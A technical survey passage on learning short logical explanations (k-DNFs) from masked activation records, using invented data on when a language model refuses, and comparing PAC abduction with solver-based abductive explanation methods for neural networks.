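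*Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (2020) extends a result from the same year by Mocanu and colleagues, who showed that implicit learning also works efficiently for standard kinds of arithmetic formulas when some values are missing. The extension allows observations to be intervals, such as 2.9 to 3.1. This seems to suit activations better than bits do, since a rounded number in a log is effectively an interval, and background rules could be inequalities between activations. But the work concerns deciding whether a claim follows, not finding a k-DNF explanation.

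### Choosing which features to record

So far the mask has been given, but an investigator planning an experiment can choose part of it by deciding which layers or features to save. *Choosing What to Observe* (Yang, preprint, October 2026) studies this choice for a different kind of abduction. In this kind, an explanation is a set of hypotheses that, together with known rules and the facts of the situation, logically implies the thing to be explained. The rules are Horn rules, which have the form "if a and b and c, then d", and some of them forbid certain combinations.

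Yang calls a set of observed variables sufficient if, for every report that they can produce, one set of hypotheses works in all situations compatible with that report. The main example has two variables, p and q, and three possible situations:

| p | q | Explanations that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a or b |
| 0 | 1 | b or c |
| 1 | 0 | a or c |

Any two of the three situations share an explanation, but no explanation works in all three, so someone who observes neither p nor q can't choose one that is sure to work. Observing p is enough, because b works when p = 0 and a works when p = 1. Observing q alone is also enough.

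The general method is to find minimal groups of situations that have no explanation in common and list the variables on which the members of each group differ. A set of observations is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one variable from every list. In the example there is one list, {p, q}. If the investigator has a second, independent question whose list is {q, r}, recording q alone is enough to answer both. The smallest sufficient set of observations may therefore depend on all the questions together.

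Finding the best plan is computationally very hard. When a circuit describes the possible situations, choosing a sufficient set within a given budget is Σ₄ᵖ-complete, three levels above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. When the situations are listed explicitly, the problem is NP-complete, even if every explanation for each situation is also given.

Yang contrasts this requirement with the statistical guarantee of Juba and colleagues. A sufficient set must work in every possible situation without exception, and the observations must be exact. Yang also warns that mistakenly leaving a situation off the list of possible ones can void the set's guarantee. Nobody can confidently list the possible combinations of a language model's internal features, so the method doesn't transfer directly. An investigator could still use the idea on a small pilot sample with every feature recorded, treating the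 combinations that occur there as the possible situations and checking which features a smaller log could leave out. The result would be guaranteed only for the pilot sample, because new prompts could produce other combinations.

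## Finding short disjunctions from masked examples

The algorithms for complete data look up the value of every term on every prompt. When features are masked, some of those values are missing, so the task's two requirements, plausibility and a low error rate, need new definitions. Juba and colleagues define both and give an algorithm whose error bound is far better than earlier bounds if a short explanation exists.

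### The task with masked features

The learner receives partial examples, the background rules, the query c and a target plausibility μ. It has to return a k-DNF h such that:

- Pr[some term of h is provable] ≥ μ (plausibility);
- Pr[¬c is provable | some term of h is provable] ≤ ε (error rate).

Both probabilities depend on what the investigator can establish from a record, so masking lowers a condition's plausibility even though the condition holds just as often. In the invented data on 1,000 prompts, (W ∧ I) ∨ S holds on 100. If each of W, I and S is missing from the log on a random 30% of prompts, at least one term is provable on only about 61 of those 100. An investigator who requires μ = 10% would then reject the explanation, even though the model has not changed.

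Juba and colleagues considered two looser definitions of plausibility. One would count a record whenever h is provable as a whole, even if no single term is. They found this reasonable but much harder to work with, and left it open. The other would count a record whenever ¬h is not provable. They rejected it because it treats every unknown case as one where h holds, including many where h is false.

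### Why an unknown outcome is not an error

The second requirement is called weak entailment. Strong entailment would require c itself to be provable in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the records where some term is provable. Unlike weak entailment, it counts records where neither c nor ¬c is provable as failures of h.

In the example of the lecturer who takes no attendance, the query is "the student doesn't attend", and no record contains the answer. The lecturer can sometimes infer that a student does attend, for instance from the rule that students who like the lecturer come to lectures. Those students are possible counterexamples. For most other students the lecturer can't prove whether they attend, so even a perfect explanation would fail strong entailment unless ε were very large. But a large ε would also admit explanations with many known counterexamples. Juba and colleagues want to keep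 ε small to rule out such explanations, and they treat unknown outcomes leniently because the result is only a hypothesis for further investigation.

The two versions are equivalent when the log always contains the model's output. Every record then contains either c or ¬c, so the recorded one is provable and, if the background rules are true, the other is not. Among the records where some term is provable, the share with ¬c provable is therefore 1 minus the share with c provable, so the two requirements are the same. A query such as "the model refuses" normally meets this condition, provided that the investigator can classify every reply.

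A query that needs human judgement, such as "the reply contains a factual error", may be answered for only some records. Suppose annotators check a random 10% of replies. An explanation that is always wrong would then have a provable counterexample in only 10% of the records where it holds, and one that is wrong half the time would have a measured error rate of 5%. If annotators checked no replies, every explanation would pass. The investigator can avoid this by computing the error rate from the checked replies alone.

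False background rules can also distort the count. If a record contradicts a rule, every term and ¬c usually become provable from that record, so it counts against every possible explanation. In DecidePAC, the same contradiction would count in favour of the claim.

### The algorithm

Given m partial examples, the procedure has three steps.

1. List every term with at most k literals over the alphabet. (If a causal graph is available, the algorithm also removes terms that the graph shows to be redundant.)
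2. For each term, count the examples in which both the term and ¬c are provable. Delete the term if there are more than μεm of them.
3. Repeatedly add the remaining term that is provable in the largest number of examples not yet covered. Stop when the chosen terms cover μm examples, and return their OR.

If the remaining terms cannot cover μm examples, the procedure fails for these values of μ and ε.

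Step 2 resembles Juba's tolerant elimination, which also compares a count with a fixed limit. Step 3 is new. Tolerant elimination returns every term that survives, whereas this algorithm returns only as many as are needed.

A program can search for proofs once per record, rather than again for each of the millions of terms, because in the usual proof systems an AND is provable exactly when each of its literals is. The program fills in every literal that follows from the observed values and the rules, and leaves the rest as \*. Checking a term then only requires looking up its literals.

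### Ten prompts worked by hand

The following data is invented. The query is again "the model refuses", which is recorded for every prompt.

| Prompt | W | I | S | F | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | \* | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | \* | \* | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 5 | \* | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | \* | yes |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | \* | 1 | no |
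| 8 | \* | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

To keep the list short, the investigator allows only terms of one or two features without negations, and tolerates no counterexamples. There are no background rules yet, so a term is provable only if the record shows all its features to be 1.

| Term | Provable on prompts | Answered prompts among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
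| W | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2, 10 | deleted |
| I | 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 4, 7 | deleted |
| S | 5, 6 | none | kept |
| F | 2, 7, 9 | 2, 7, 9 | deleted |
| W ∧ I | 1, 3 | none | kept |
| W ∧ F | 2 | 2 | deleted |
| I ∧ F | 7 | 7 | deleted |
| W ∧ S, I ∧ S, S ∧ F | none | none | kept |

W ∧ I and S each cover two prompts, so the greedy step picks one and then the other. The result, (W ∧ I) ∨ S, covers four of the ten prompts. The three terms in the last row remain only because they were never provable. Strict elimination would have included them in its answer, but the greedy step leaves them out because it only adds terms that cover new prompts.

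The explanation misses prompt 8, a refusal where W is masked. Its visible values are I = 1, S = 0 and F = 0. Prompt 4 has the same three values but was answered, so any term provable on prompt 8 is also provable on prompt 4, even if negated literals are allowed.

Now suppose the log also records a feature G, "the prompt mentions a firearm", which is true only on prompt 8, and the investigator supplies the rule "if G then W". Both W and W ∧ I are then provable on prompt 8, so the same explanation now covers five prompts. The rule lets the algorithm meet a target of μ = 50%, which it would otherwise have missed. The rule has this effect even if the investigator leaves G out of the alphabet.

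The table also shows a problem with counting h as holding whenever ¬h is not provable. (W ∧ I) ∨ S would then hold on seven prompts, including prompts 2 and 7, where the model answered. Its error rate would be 2/7, or 29%, even if I is actually false on prompt 2 and S is actually false on prompt 7.

### Errors that the mask hides

The definition Juba and colleagues chose has the opposite weakness, because it can miss real exceptions. If I is actually 1 on prompt 2, then W ∧ I is true there and the model answered, so the prompt is a real exception. The algorithm can't count it because W ∧ I is not provable. Prompt 2 has a fictional framing, as did all three exceptions to the explanation in the larger invented data set.

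The guarantee on the error rate applies only to records where some term is provable. This limit matters most when the mask depends on the output. Suppose annotators label W on every refused prompt but on only 5% of the answered ones, because refusals seem more interesting. In the data on 1,000 prompts, W is true on 62 refused and 138 answered prompts, so its real error rate is 69%. The log would contain W = 1 for the 62 refusals and about seven answered prompts. The measured error rate would therefore be 10%, or zero if the annotators labelled only refusals.

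The theorem still holds in these cases because it allows arbitrary masks and its error rate is defined on the records. But the investigator wants a different error rate. To learn how often the model refuses when W is true, the investigator should decide which features to record without looking at the output. Checking a random sample of fully recorded prompts would also reveal the problem.

### Why the result is reliable

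Suppose there is a good explanation h\* with r terms. Some term of h\* is provable in at least a fraction (1 + γ)μ of records, and both a term of h\* and ¬c are provable in at most a fraction (1 − γ)με of records. The margin γ allows for sampling error.

The terms of h\* very likely survive step 2. If a term of h\* and ¬c are both provable in a record, that record is an error of h\*. At most (1 − γ)με of all records are therefore counterexamples to any given term of h\*. With enough data, the observed share is very unlikely to exceed με. Similarly, a term with counterexamples in more than (1 + γ)με of all records is very unlikely to survive.

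This step depends on a suitable choice of μ. The theorem bounds the error rate of h\*, so if h\* is much more plausible than μ, it can make more errors in total, and step 2 may delete its terms. Juba and colleagues assume that the investigator already has an estimate of the right μ, and cite Juba's method for finding one by repeated guesses.

The greedy step then needs only a limited number of terms. Let T = μm be the number of examples it has to cover, and suppose it is still R short. The terms of h\* together cover at least T examples. At most T − R of these are already covered, so the terms of h\* cover at least R new ones, and one of the r terms must cover at least R/r of them. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each addition reduces the shortfall to at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of what it was. After j additions, the shortfall is at most

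T(1 − 1/r)^j < T · e^(−j/r).

Once j reaches r ln T, the shortfall is below 1, so it must be zero because it is a whole number. The algorithm therefore returns at most about r′ = r ln(μm) terms.

The greedy algorithm can return more terms than h\*. Suppose h\* consists of one term that covers examples 1 to 3 and another that covers examples 4 to 6, while a third term covers examples 2 to 5. The greedy algorithm picks the third term first and then needs both of the others to cover examples 1 and 6, so it returns three terms instead of two. Juba and colleagues cite a result by Feige that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm for set cover has a substantially better worst-case ratio than the greedy one.

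Finally, the errors add up. Each of the r′ returned terms has counterexamples in at most (1 + γ)με of all records. By the union bound, the whole disjunction has counterexamples in at most r′(1 + γ)με. The plausibility of the result is at least (1 − γ)μ, and dividing by it gives

error rate ≤ r′ · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · ε.

The bound for tolerant elimination comes from the same addition of errors, but there the number of terms can be as large as N, the number of all possible terms. Replacing N with r ln(μm) accounts for nearly all the improvement. (One of the paper's intermediate claims omits the factor r′, but its proof includes it.)

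The promised plausibility also has to hold for new prompts. There are at most N^(r′) disjunctions of r′ terms, compared with 2^N disjunctions of any length, so the number of examples the union bound requires for this grows with r′ ln N instead of N.

### The guarantee in numbers

The sample size that Juba and colleagues print is

m = (6r/(μγ²)) · (ln(3r/γ²) + ln ln(2N/δ)) · ln((2N + 4)/δ).

For 1,000 features and k = 2, N is about 2.0 million. With μ = δ = 0.05, γ = 0.5 and a best explanation of three terms, the formula gives about 170,000 examples. The greedy step then has to cover 8,500 of them and may return 3 × ln 8,500 ≈ 27 terms. The factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) is 3, so the bound on the error rate is 81ε.

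This bound is useful only when ε is below about 1.2%, because above that it exceeds 100%. A list of 27 terms is also nine times as long as the best explanation and much harder to read. The number of features hardly affects the bound, which rises only from 81ε to 87ε with a million features instead of 1,000. However, listing and testing the two trillion possible terms would then take too long.

Most of the 27 terms may serve only to cover the last few examples. With r = 3, six terms are enough to cover 90% of the target by the greedy argument, because (2/3)^6 is below 0.1. An investigator who stops at six terms gets a bound of about 20ε but loses a tenth of the plausibility. Juba and colleagues don't propose this change, but it follows from the same proof and would probably make the result easier to read.

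The bound also guarantees little about any one term. As in tolerant elimination, step 2 limits the number of counterexamples, not their rate. With ε = 1%, the limit is 85 counterexamples in a sample of 170,000. A term that is provable on 80 prompts, all of them answered, would survive, and the greedy step could add it near the end if no other term covered more new examples.

### A missing factor in the sample size

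The printed formula for m doesn't contain ε. This is surprising, because step 2 has to estimate how often an event of probability around με occurs, and rarer events need larger samples.

The proof uses the Chernoff bound, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true one. For an event with probability p, the chance that the observed frequency falls below (1 − a)p is at most e^(−mpa²/2). Here p = (1 + γ)με and the proof takes a = γ/2. To keep the chance below δ′ for each term, the sample size must satisfy

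m ≥ 8 ln(1/δ′) / ((1 + γ)γ²με).

The paper has 12 ln(1/δ′)/(μγ²) here, without the ε, which gives too few examples. If ε = 0.1% in the example above, the limit with 170,000 examples is eight counterexamples. A term whose true rate of counterexamples is 1.5με, the most that the proof allows, has 12.7 on average and passes the test about 11% of the time. The proof requires this probability to be at most 1 in 80 million, because there are two million terms to test.

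The omission of 1/ε appears to be a slip. The remark on DecidePAC in the same paper includes it, and so do the sample sizes for the algorithms of Juba and of Zhang and colleagues. The 2017 preprint by Juba and colleagues has a slightly different formula, also without ε. Juba and Li later restated the method for explaining one given input, and their formula includes 1/ε.

A larger sample repairs the proof, but it also gives the greedy step more examples to cover, so the bound on the number of terms rises. For 1,000 features, k = 2, r = 3 and the same μ, δ and γ, the corrected figures are:

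| ε | Examples needed | Terms the greedy step may return | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 780,000 | 32 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 7.8 million | 39 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 78 million | 46 | 1.4% |

The paper summarises its blow-up factor as r times a sum of slowly growing terms, such as log log n. The correction adds log(1/ε) to that sum, which is larger than log log n for realistic values. An investigator could avoid the extra terms by using the full sample for the deletions in step 2 and only 170,000 of the examples for the greedy step.

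Even after the correction, the greedy method needs far less data than strict elimination. Suppose an exception-free explanation with three terms exists, and the investigator wants a guaranteed error rate of 5%. With 1,000 features and k = 2, the greedy method needs about 19 million examples and elimination about 550 million. With 16,000 features, the figures are about 26 million and 140 billion. The comparison slightly favours the greedy method because, with γ = 0.5, it guarantees only half the target plausibility, while elimination guarantees all of it.

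The computation may also be feasible for short terms. A processor can check a term on 64 examples at once. At a billion such checks per second, step 2 with 16,000 features would take two to three days for k = 2 and about a century for k = 3.

### Comparing the three algorithms

For 1,000 features, k = 2, ε = 0.1% and γ = 0.5, the blow-up factors are roughly as follows.

| Algorithm | Terms in the best explanation | Blow-up factor |
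|---|---|---|
| Tolerant elimination | any number | 128 million |
| Covering algorithm of Zhang and colleagues | any number | tens of thousands |
| Greedy covering | 3 | 120 |
| Greedy covering | 10 | 390 |
| Greedy covering | 100 | 3,900 |
| Greedy covering | 1,000 | 46,000 |

The first two factors are of order n^k and √(n^k), and they don't improve when the best explanation is short. The greedy method has the best guarantee until the best explanation reaches several hundred terms, which is already too many for a person to want to read. Juba and colleagues expect the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues to also do better than its general bound on short explanations, but they don't prove it.

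The difference comes from how the two covering methods treat errors. Zhang and colleagues assign each term a penalty and try to choose terms whose errors overlap. Juba and colleagues ignore the overlap and treat all surviving terms as equally bad, so they only have to minimise the number of terms. This is crude, but when three terms suffice, the total error can't be large.

There is little evidence on how the greedy method performs in practice. The 2018 paper reports no experiments. Juba and Li mention that Hainline and colleagues used the method in 2019 and found it effective for conditional linear regression, which looks for a part of the data where a linear model fits well. Juba and Li also suggest the method as a faster alternative to their own algorithm, which took two days on the loan data. Neither comment is about masked features.

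### How small can the blow-up be?

Juba and colleagues left two questions open. The first is how the blow-up must depend on the number of terms in the best explanation, or on the number of possible terms. They had no proof that any blow-up is necessary for short explanations.

When r is very small, a program can test every disjunction of r terms. This takes polynomial time for a fixed r and, with enough examples, finds a disjunction nearly as good as the best. But two million terms form about 10^18 triples, so exhaustive search could work only if step 2 left few terms. If 1,000 survived, a program could check all 166 million triples in hours. The open question is whether an efficient algorithm can avoid this growth in the number of combinations when r is not fixed in advance.

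Later work has answered this only in part. In 2020, Juba and Li wrote that they still had no idea whether the known factors were close to optimal. Hardness is difficult to prove partly because the task allows improper learning. More is known about learners that must return a disjunction. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Vitaly Feldman on the related task of minimising all classification errors, which shows that finding a 1-DNF whose error is within a factor of 2^√(log n) of the best is intractable, although this factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

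Chlamtáč and colleagues show that, if their conjecture holds, the approximation factor for red-blue set cover must be near the fourth root of the number of sets. This is consistent with the much smaller factor for short explanations. The greedy argument also gives a factor of about r times a logarithm for red-blue set cover, so the hard cases must be ones where the best cover uses many sets. With two million sets, the fourth root is about 38, so the result gives no reason to think that explanations with three or four terms are hard to find.

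### Explanations that are provable only as a whole

The second question concerns the looser definition of plausibility. Suppose a safety filter flags prompts that mention a weapon (W) or self-harm (S), without recording which. The investigator can add the rule "if flagged, then W or S". On a flagged prompt where W and S are both masked, W ∨ S is provable, but neither W nor S alone is. If the model refuses nearly all flagged prompts, W ∨ S is a good explanation of the refusals, but the algorithm gives it no credit for any record where both are masked.

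The greedy step can't handle this case because it chooses terms by adding up the records each one covers by itself, and W ∨ S is provable on some records where neither W nor S is provable alone.

Step 2 fails too. Suppose W is masked in every record. Then neither W nor ¬W is ever provable, so neither has a provable counterexample, and both are kept. But W ∨ ¬W is provable in every record, including all those where the model answered. Two terms without provable counterexamples can therefore form a useless explanation, and testing terms one at a time cannot detect this.

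Juba and colleagues thought an efficient algorithm could still exist, and no later paper appears to have found one or ruled it out. Juba and Li leave the masked version of their task to the reader. Yang cites the 2018 paper but studies a different question. Until there is a better method, an investigator who suspects such a case can test a few candidate disjunctions directly. This involves searching each record for a proof of the whole formula and counting how often the model answered when a proof exists.

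## Logical rules over activations in existing studies

Other researchers have used different algorithms from Juba's to look for logical conditions inside neural networks. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Divya Gopinath and colleagues studied networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive. They treated each hidden neuron as a bit that is either on or off for a given input, and looked for patterns of on and off neurons that imply an output, such as a particular predicted class.

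They looked for candidate patterns in one layer by recording which neurons were on for many inputs and training a decision tree to predict the output from these bits. Each path through the tree is an AND of literals, so the paths that lead to one class form a DNF. A solver could then check whether a pattern implies the output for every possible input. They applied the method to a classifier of handwritten digits and to a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. The tree-learning step resembles the abduction task, but a path can be long, and tree learning is not guaranteed to find a good short rule when one exists.

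A toy network from Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, shows what such a pattern can look like. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The score is h₁ − 4h₂ for the first class and −h₁ + 4h₂ for the second. The network predicts the class with the higher score, or the first class if the scores are tied. If h₂ is off, the scores are h₁ and −h₁, so the network always predicts the first class. The literal "h₂ is off" is therefore an explanation of that prediction with no exceptions.

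If the inputs are spread evenly over the cube of possible values, the network predicts the first class for 91% of them. These are the 83% where h₂ is off and another 8% where both neurons are on and h₁ is at least four times h₂. The second class also occurs when both neurons are on, so no rule over these two bits can separate that 8% from the second class.

### Explaining a neuron by labelled concepts

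The query can also be a neuron, with human labels as the features. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas counted a neuron of an image classifier as on wherever its activation was unusually high. They then searched for a formula that joined labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT and matched where the neuron was on. Their beam search extended only the few best formulas at each step, so it could miss the best one overall. Some neurons matched a coherent abstract concept, and others matched a mixture of unrelated ones. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, many neurons tracked superficial cues in the wording.

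Mu and Andreas scored formulas by intersection over union, which is the number of cases where the formula and the neuron are both on, divided by the number where at least one is on. A formula's score falls with every case it misses, whereas abduction only requires a sufficient condition. In the invented refusal data, S has no exceptions but scores only 50/120, or 42%, because it covers less than half of the refusals. (W ∧ I) ∨ S has three exceptions and scores 97/123, or 79%. Intersection over union is the better measure for a complete description of a neuron, while error rate and plausibility are better for a condition under which the neuron is reliably on.

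Treating missing labels as negative can also distort a label's score. Suppose a neuron is on for 70 images, 80 images show a boat, and 60 images belong to both groups. The label "boat" scores 60/90, or 67%. If annotators checked only a random half of the images for boats, and the investigator reads every missing label as "no boat", the label is 1 on about 40 images, 30 of them with the neuron on, and the score falls to 30/80, or 38%. The literal "no boat" also becomes true for about 40 images that do show a boat.

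With partial examples, the investigator would instead record each missing label as \*. The plausibility of "boat" would then fall by half, but its measured error rate would be about 25%, as with complete labels. Background rules such as "if sailing boat, then boat" could recover some of the missing labels.

### Explanations that must hold for every input

Researchers who apply logic solvers to neural networks use "abductive explanation" in a stricter sense, to mean a set of input values that fixes the network's output and contains no redundant value. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves a loan for a 30-year-old with an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history. If the network would approve anyone with a job and a good loan history, those two facts are an abductive explanation.

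The standard method, which Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019, starts with all the input values and tries to remove them one at a time. It writes the network as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU neuron. To test whether a value such as income is needed, a solver searches for an input that keeps the other remaining values, changes the income, and gets a different output. If no such input exists, the method removes income.

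Computing time rises steeply with the size of the network. Queiroz and colleagues explained the predictions of networks with 16 neurons per layer on a laptop processor. To speed up the solver, they split the range of up to three inputs in half. Some neurons are always on or always off within one half, so they no longer need a yes-or-no variable there. The table gives the total time for a fixed set of explanations on two datasets.

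| Hidden layers | Australian, uncut | Australian, three inputs cut | Heart, uncut | Heart, three inputs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 s | 34 s | 10 s | 13 s |
| 3 | 150 s | 153 s | 70 s | 59 s |
| 4 | 6,156 s | 3,867 s | 3,318 s | 1,974 s |

Cutting saved up to 40% of the time with four layers, but it slowed explanation on some other datasets. Without cuts, going from two layers to four, which added 32 neurons, multiplied the time by about 190 on one dataset and 340 on the other. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) saves more time by first computing a rough range for each neuron. Sometimes these ranges are enough to prove that an input is unnecessary, and otherwise they simplify the solver's problem. This reduced explanation time by up to 89%, but growth like that from two layers to four would still be a serious obstacle for large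 networks.

### Fixing neurons to the states they have on one input

Kolárik and colleagues use the on/off pattern to make the solver's work easier. For the input they want to explain, they record which hidden neurons are on, and then do one of three things:

- "Guide-all" tells the solver to try each neuron's recorded state first, but leaves the other state open.
- "Fix-all" allows only the recorded states and adds them to the explanation as conditions.
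- "Hybrid" finds a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently. It leaves the neurons that switch between the two inputs free and fixes the rest.

An explanation remains correct when a neuron is fixed because it then applies only to inputs that put the neuron in that state. In the toy network, explaining the input (1, 1, 3) with both neurons fixed adds the conditions 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 (h₁ is on) and −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ 0 (h₂ is off).

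The experiments covered three image datasets and two medical ones, with 100 inputs from each. The networks had 50 neurons per hidden layer, with up to 14 layers for images and 8 for medical data. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes, depending on the dataset. On the heart-attack networks, the earlier method without guiding or fixing never finished on those with more than four layers. Fix-all was usually the fastest on traffic signs and medical data, but it ran out of time on the deeper networks for the other two image datasets. Hybrid avoided most of these timeouts.

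Although Fix-all adds conditions, it gave wider explanations than Guide-all on heart-attack networks with one to four layers. Every explanation from Guide-all lay inside the corresponding one from Fix-all. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region with the same on/off pattern is still large, and that its simpler shape makes it easier for the solver to generalise from the original input.

The explanations are far too long for a person to read. With 14 layers, Fix-all alone adds up to 700 conditions. A single explanation can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX, a tool that lists sufficient input features. Kolárik and colleagues argue that their explanations are still useful because software can visualise them in seconds, for example by showing how much each pixel of a digit can darken before the guarantee no longer holds. This helps explain how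 the network behaves near one image, but it doesn't give the investigator a short condition on the activations.

A variant of the method looks for simple facts about each layer, such as an upper or lower limit on one neuron's value, and combines the ones it can prove into an explanation. Such an explanation is closer to a rule over activations. Fixing the neurons' states made the variant much faster on the medical data, but the prototype timed out on every image task.

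### Removing many inputs at once

Testing inputs one at a time is slow, but inputs that are each unnecessary on their own can't always be removed together, because the output may depend on keeping at least one of them. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by limiting the combined effect of the removed inputs. For each rival class, it computes a linear upper bound on how far that class could rise relative to the predicted class, which gives the most each input could contribute to closing the gap between the two. A group of inputs can vary freely if, for every rival, these maximum contributions add up to no more than the gap at the original input.

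Their example has two rival classes, with budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing the first input uses 2 and 8 of these budgets, the second 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. The greedy method first frees the third input, because the largest share it uses of either budget, 30%, is the smallest among the three inputs. It then frees the first, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing the second as well would raise the first total to 12, over the budget of 10, so that input stays in the explanation.

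The linear bounds are loose when many inputs vary at once. FAME therefore first assumes that only a limited number change, frees a group of inputs on that basis, and recomputes tighter bounds before the next round. Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+, a newer version of VeriX, on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table shows the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

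| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, its explanations were about 20 features larger, although the paper says they are consistently smaller. Even the smallest explanations contain an average of 114 of the 784 pixels in a digit, and the guarantee covers only changes of at most 0.05 to each of the other pixels.

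The largest network in the FAME experiments was a small residual network for colour photographs, with five convolutional and two linear layers. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it, while FAME took about 32 minutes per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU. After repeated rounds, FAME had freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, which leaves 548 in the explanation. The paper also gives an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which would leave 783. The final stage should only free more pixels, and the paper doesn't explain why the number falls.

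### Short explanations for both outcomes

The explanations that the solver methods produce for a given network are often long. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, study which rules always have short explanations. They call a rule interpretable if, for every input, at most k of that input's feature values are enough to guarantee the rule's output, whether that output is yes or no. They prove that a rule is interpretable exactly when both it and its negation can be written as k-DNFs.

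The rule (W ∧ I) ∨ S meets this condition for k = 2. Its negation is (¬W ∧ ¬S) ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬S). If a model refused exactly when the rule was true, every answered prompt would also have a two-feature explanation, either "no weapon and no self-harm" or "no request for instructions and no self-harm".

Cooper and colleagues also prove that such a rule never needs more than k^k terms, however many features there are, which gives 4 terms for k = 2 and 27 for k = 3. For k = 2, the rule can depend on at most four features. Greedy covering has its best guarantees when a good explanation has few terms, so it would suit an output with short explanations on both sides.

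But few outputs of a large network are likely to meet this condition. A majority vote among 15 features, for example, needs terms with eight literals, because seven votes on one side can't settle the result. A network that adds up many weak signals may need far longer terms. Even then, an ordinary k-DNF could explain some of the refusals.

Cooper and colleagues propose nested k-DNFs for learning interpretable rules from data. They arrange k² literals in a square grid, and each term takes some number of literals from the left end of each row, with at most k in total. They compared these rules with decision trees of depth k on eleven tabular datasets with 11 to 68 binary features. Accuracy was broadly similar, and the DNFs were usually shorter. On the Compas dataset with k = 4, both methods were about 66% accurate, but the DNF averaged 4.2 terms and the tree averaged 15.6 leaves. This size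 comparison somewhat favors the DNFs because a tree's leaves cover both classes, while a DNF's terms cover only one.

The extra condition lowered accuracy on one dataset of 958 finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the task is to recognise a win for x. An ordinary 3-DNF does this perfectly, with one term for each of the eight lines on the board. The nested 3-DNFs were 70% accurate, or 76% when they described the opposite class. None of these experiments used a neural network, and the paper gives no running times.

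### Comparison with learning from examples

The three approaches differ from PAC abduction, the learning of k-DNF explanations from random examples, on four main points.

| Approach | What the investigator needs | Inputs a rule covers | Guarantee | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC abduction | Recorded features and outputs | Many | Error rate and plausibility, with high probability | Allowed |
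| Kolárik and colleagues | All the weights | One input and a region around it | No exceptions in the region | Not allowed |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | All the weights | One input and limited changes to it | No exceptions within those limits | Not allowed |
| Cooper and colleagues | Complete labelled data | Many | Every output of the learned rule has a short explanation | Not allowed |

If the investigator started from a hidden layer, a solver would have to check combinations of activations that never arise, so it could reject a condition that works on all realistic prompts.

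*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes a version closer to PAC abduction. A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set S of features such that inputs that agree with the given one on S produce the same output with probability at least 1 − δ. If the features are bits, S is a term that is true of the given input and has an error rate of at most δ. But the definition has no plausibility requirement.

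Even with this relaxation, small sets are hard to find. Bassan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a set whose size is within a factor of n^(1−a) of the smallest, for any constant a > 0, where n is the number of inputs. Listing all n inputs is already within a factor of n, so no efficient method can do much better in the worst case unless P = NP. Bassan and colleagues propose training a network to output a small sufficient set with each prediction, which avoids the search but requires a new training run.

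"Missing" also has another meaning in methods of this kind. To test a set of features, an investigator may replace all the other inputs with a standard value, such as the mask token that some language models are trained with. The network then computes its output from an altered input, which Bassan and colleagues warn may be unlike anything in its training data. In a partial example, the network processed the complete input, and only the investigator's record has gaps.

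### The cost of searching 16,384 features

PAC abduction needs no solver, so the size of the network matters only for producing the records. The size of the alphabet matters far more, because 16,384 features give about 537 million pairs of literals and 5.9 trillion triples.

Suppose the best explanation has three terms and an error rate of 0.1%, and the investigator wants a plausibility of 5%. With the same settings as before and the corrected sample size, greedy covering needs about ten million fully recorded prompts and guarantees an error rate of at most 12%. The bits take up about 21 gigabytes. At the processor speed assumed earlier, testing all the pairs would take about a day. Testing all the triples would need about 14 million prompts and take roughly 40 years. Running ten million prompts through a large language model would probably cost more than the search over pairs.

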